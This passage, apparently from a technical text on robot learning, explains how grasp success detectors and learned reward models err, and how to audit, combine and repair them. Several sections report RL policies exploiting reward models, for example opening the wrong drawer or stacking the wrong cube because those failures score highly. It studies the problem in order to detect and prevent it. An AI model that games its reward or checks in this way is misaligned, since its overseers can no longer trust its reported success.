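A program can catch many false successes by comparing two sensors that fail for different reasons. It can require both to register a success, or accept a success from either. Levine and colleagues used a finger check and a drop test, and seem to have accepted a success from either.

Suppose the finger check passes 3% of failed grasps and rejects 20% of successful ones, while the drop test passes 2% and rejects 5%. If these errors are independent, requiring both checks to pass gives a false positive rate of $0.03 \times 0.02 = 0.06\%$ and a false negative rate of $1 - 0.80 \times 0.95 = 24\%$. Requiring only one to pass gives a false positive rate of $1 - 0.97 \times 0.98 = 4.9\%$ and a false negative rate of $0.20 \times 0.05 = 1\%$.

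| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Precision if 1% of attempts succeed | Precision if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger check alone | 3% | 20% | 21% | 96% |
| Drop test alone | 2% | 5% | 32% | 98% |
| Either | 4.9% | 1% | 17% | 95% |
| Both | 0.06% | 24% | 93% | 99.9% |

Requiring both helps most early in training, when successes are rare and most of the success labels from the other three rules would be false. But 24% of real successes then get no reward. Most of those would involve thin objects, so the policy could learn to avoid such objects.

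A person could instead judge the attempts on which the two checks disagree. If half of all attempts succeed, the checks disagree on about 14%, so a project with 800,000 attempts would need more than 110,000 human judgments.

The 0.06% figure also depends on the two checks' errors being independent. If a single cause makes both checks wrongly pass in 1% of failed attempts, requiring both still passes at least 1%. For example, when a robot lifts a sponge instead of a mug, the finger gap, the drop test and a touch sensor all indicate success, and another grip sensor would too. Training can make this worse, because the only failures that still earn reward are those that pass every check.

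In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues combined two detectors that were more likely to fail in different ways. They multiplied Robometer's score on the drawer task by the output of a small classifier, so scores of 0.8 and 0.1 would give a reward of only 0.08. The classifier used images from different cameras and had learned from 384 attempts that the simulator labelled. Among nearly 21,000 simulated attempts, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 156 of the 256 that Robometer scored highest, compared with 10 of the 256 with the highest product. However, every task needs its own classifier, and a general reward model was supposed to remove that work.

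A detector can also learn to combine sensors. In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability*, the original labels, based mainly on the object's height, agreed with human verdicts on 92.3% of 10,000 attempts. A later detector that combined joint positions, touch images, sound and an outside camera agreed on 99.1%, even for objects left out of its training. Joint positions alone reached 97.8%, so most of the gain probably came from training on human-checked labels rather than from using more sensors. All attempts used the same robot hand, so another hand might need new labels.

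### Waiting, shaking and pulling

Two accurate sensors can still indicate a successful grasp when the object is about to fall. The easiest remedy is to wait before taking the reading. The robot in *The Feeling of Success* (2017) held each object in the air for 2 seconds, and Calandra and colleagues later used 4 seconds.

Waiting catches slow slips, but four seconds on each of QT-Opt's 580,000 attempts would have added about 640 hours to the project's 800 robot hours. A robot could save some of that time by waiting only when something seems to be in the gripper. A grip that holds during the wait may still fail once the arm starts moving.

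In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) argue that force-sensor labels, such as those in Pinto and Gupta's earlier project, often count unstable grasps as good. They therefore tested grasps more harshly by training a second neural network as an opponent. Whenever a Baxter robot grasped an object, the opponent chose one of 15 ways to shake it, and the gripper moved back and forth twice a second. In a later stage, the opponent chose one of 36 ways for the robot's other arm to grab the object and pull.

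In the shaking stage, the robot succeeded in about 2,400 of 9,000 grasps, and shaking then dislodged about 500 of those objects. In the pulling stage, it succeeded in about 700 of 2,000 grasps, and the other arm pulled away about 200 of those objects. The team had reduced the grip force from 35 to 7 newtons to make objects easier to dislodge, so the robot would probably lose a smaller share of them at full force.

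The grasping network learned from a reduced success label,

$$y = 1 - \alpha P,$$

where $P$ is the opponent's estimated chance of dislodging the object with its best move, and $\alpha$ sets how much that chance counts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a grasp that the opponent expects to break 60% of the time gets a label of 0.7, even if it survives. A failed grasp still gets 0.

The final test counted a success if the robot lifted an unfamiliar object 30 centimetres. Each percentage comes from 100 attempts with 10 objects.

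| Training | Low grip force | Full grip force |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grasps only | 47% | 68% |
| With shaking | 58% | 80% |
| With shaking, then pulling | 65% | 82% |

The network trained on ordinary grasps had more data (56,000 attempts, against about 51,000), so the amount of data can't explain the improvement. But the samples are small. At full force, the gain from shaking has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 24 percentage points, and the further 2 points from pulling could easily be due to chance. Success with one hand tool fell from 10 out of 10 to 6.

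These tests take time, can make the robot drop objects and, for pulling, require a second arm. A very hard shake would also reject grips that are good enough for careful carrying, and could teach a robot to squeeze too tightly. Shaking doesn't correct a faulty sensor, so an encoder that reads too high on an empty gripper will still do so afterwards. A wrong object will also pass if it is held firmly.

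### Separate cameras and new labels

MT-Opt used two side cameras and sent their images only to the success detector. With these views, the detector should catch attempts that look successful from only one angle, such as a gripper held in front of an object without touching it.

Hiding these images from the policy gives limited protection, because the policy learns what the detector rewards from the reward itself. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Robometer's camera was separate from the policy's two cameras, and wrong-object failures still increased. A hidden camera does prevent the policy from reacting to details visible only in that view, such as a reflection that comes and goes. But somebody has to install the extra cameras, and the detector may need retraining if one moves.

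Kalashnikov and colleagues labelled the policy's newest attempts and retrained the detector. This can catch a trick that was missing from the original training images. It can also correct older data, because MT-Opt's software assigned rewards to stored attempts as it loaded them, so a retrained detector could remove a reward that an earlier version had given by mistake.

The 5,000 or so labels for each task would take a person about seven hours at five seconds per image, or less where the software could infer a label. But until the next round of labelling, the policy trains on the current detector's mistakes, and a trick that first appears after labelling stops will go undetected.

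### Auditing the labels

An audit measures how many errors remain. A person watches a random sample of attempts and compares their own verdicts with the recorded labels. Giving that person evidence the detector didn't have, such as another camera angle, helps because a misleading view can cause both to make the same mistake.

Measuring the false positive rate $a$ requires a sample of attempts that truly failed. The chance that the detector marks none of 300 such attempts as successes is $(1-a)^{300}$, which is 5% when $a$ is 0.0099. An audit that finds no false positives among 300 failures therefore puts the rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. If an audit finds none among $n$ failures, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

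Failures become harder to find as the policy improves. If it succeeds 90% of the time, a person has to watch about 3,000 randomly chosen attempts to find 300 failures, which takes a little over four hours at five seconds each.

Sampling recorded successes is quicker, because the labels already identify them, but it measures precision. Suppose a detector records success on 90% of attempts and 1% of those successes are false. False successes then make up 0.9% of all attempts. If the recorded failures are all real, true failures make up 10.9%, and

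$$a = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 8.3\%.$$

The detector has 99% precision but labels one in 12 failures as a success. Early in training, successes can be so rare that precision is low even if $a$ is small.

A useful audit covers recorded successes as well as recorded failures. In QT-Opt's main test, watching the roughly 686 recorded successes would have taken about an hour at five seconds each.

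Once an audit has measured both error rates, they can correct the overall success rate. Rearranging the formula for the recorded rate, $q = a + (1-a-b)p$, gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $q = 0.90$, $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.02$, the true rate is $0.85/0.93$, or about 0.914. The correction raises the score because successes far outnumber failures, so the detector misses more successes than it passes failures. With $q = 0.10$ and the same error rates, the correction lowers the score to about 0.054.

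*Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning* provides real figures, because its researchers checked every label.

| | Truly held | Truly not held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled success | 4,361 | 415 | 4,776 |
| Labelled failure | 351 | 4,873 | 5,224 |
| Total | 4,712 | 5,288 | 10,000 |

Here $a$ is $415/5{,}288$, or 7.8%, $b$ is $351/4{,}712$, or 7.4%, and precision is 91.3%. The recorded success rate was 47.8% and the true rate was 47.1%. The rates are close even though 766 labels were wrong, because the false successes and missed successes almost cancelled out. An accurate overall success rate is therefore poor evidence that individual labels are accurate. The robot chose these grasps at random, so none of the false successes can be an exploit.

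The correction formula works only while $a$ and $b$ describe the current policy. Each is an average over the kinds of attempts the policy makes, and training changes that mix. If more of the failures are of a kind that the detector records as successes, $a$ might rise from 0.05 to 0.50. A recorded rate of 90% would then mean a true rate of $0.40/0.48$, or 83%, while the old values would still give 91%. The false negative rate can also change, for example when a policy learns to avoid thin objects. Both rates need to be measured again after any substantial training.

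A small audit can miss rare false successes. If one recorded success in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 300 recorded successes has only a 26% chance of including a false one.

### Testing the reward before training

Luo and colleagues propose a check that can flag a bad reward before it changes the policy. Researchers run the starting policy, sort its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and score each attempt with the reward model they plan to use. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, the check predicts that training will make these failures more common.

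On the drawer task, the comparison is with the average for all attempts; on the stacking task, it is with correct stacks. The table shows five of the nine cases the team tested, including two with a repaired reward.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Success score | Average score | Prediction for wrong-object failures | Rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 | More | 14%, 25% |
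| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | More | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.27 | No increase | 14%, 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | More | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.19 | No increase | 20%, 0% |

The small rise in the third row was no larger than the rise under an accurate reward. All nine predictions were correct, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. That is a good record, but it comes from one team and two tasks.

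The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and on a physical robot a person can label the attempts from video. But it can only flag kinds of failure that somebody thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

### Putting unrequested objects back

When the check flags a reward, gentler training only slows the problem. Withholding the reward whenever an unrequested object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

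Luo and colleagues' fix changes the images that the reward model, Robometer, scores. After each simulated attempt, the program copies the simulator's state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the images again. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show the arm moving but the upper drawer staying closed, so Robometer can't reward the robot for opening it.

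The repair needs no success labels. In simulation, training with the repaired reward eliminated wrong-cube stacks in the arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had increased them, and raised success from 19% to 82%. As a control, the team re-rendered the images without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks.

Three drawer policies trained with the repaired reward then ran on the physical arm for a total of 120 trials. They opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer's original scores, and succeeded in 18.3%, compared with 17.5%. The 95% interval for the reduction in wrong-drawer openings runs from about 3 to 23 percentage points. These trials all took place after the others, so a gradual change in the hardware could account for some of the difference.

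The repair can also hide side effects. If the robot drags another drawer open while opening the right one, the new images show only the right drawer opening, and the attempt can earn full reward. In simulation, the share of all attempts, successful or not, that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 percentage points with the repaired reward and 5.0 with the accurate one, so the repair did no extra harm there. But a task that requires the robot to leave other objects alone would need a separate check.

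Luo and colleagues applied the repair only during training in simulation, where a program can move a drawer back and render the same attempt again. A robot learning on hardware has only the original camera images. Software might be able to remove the unrequested movements from those images, but editing mistakes could cause new labelling errors.
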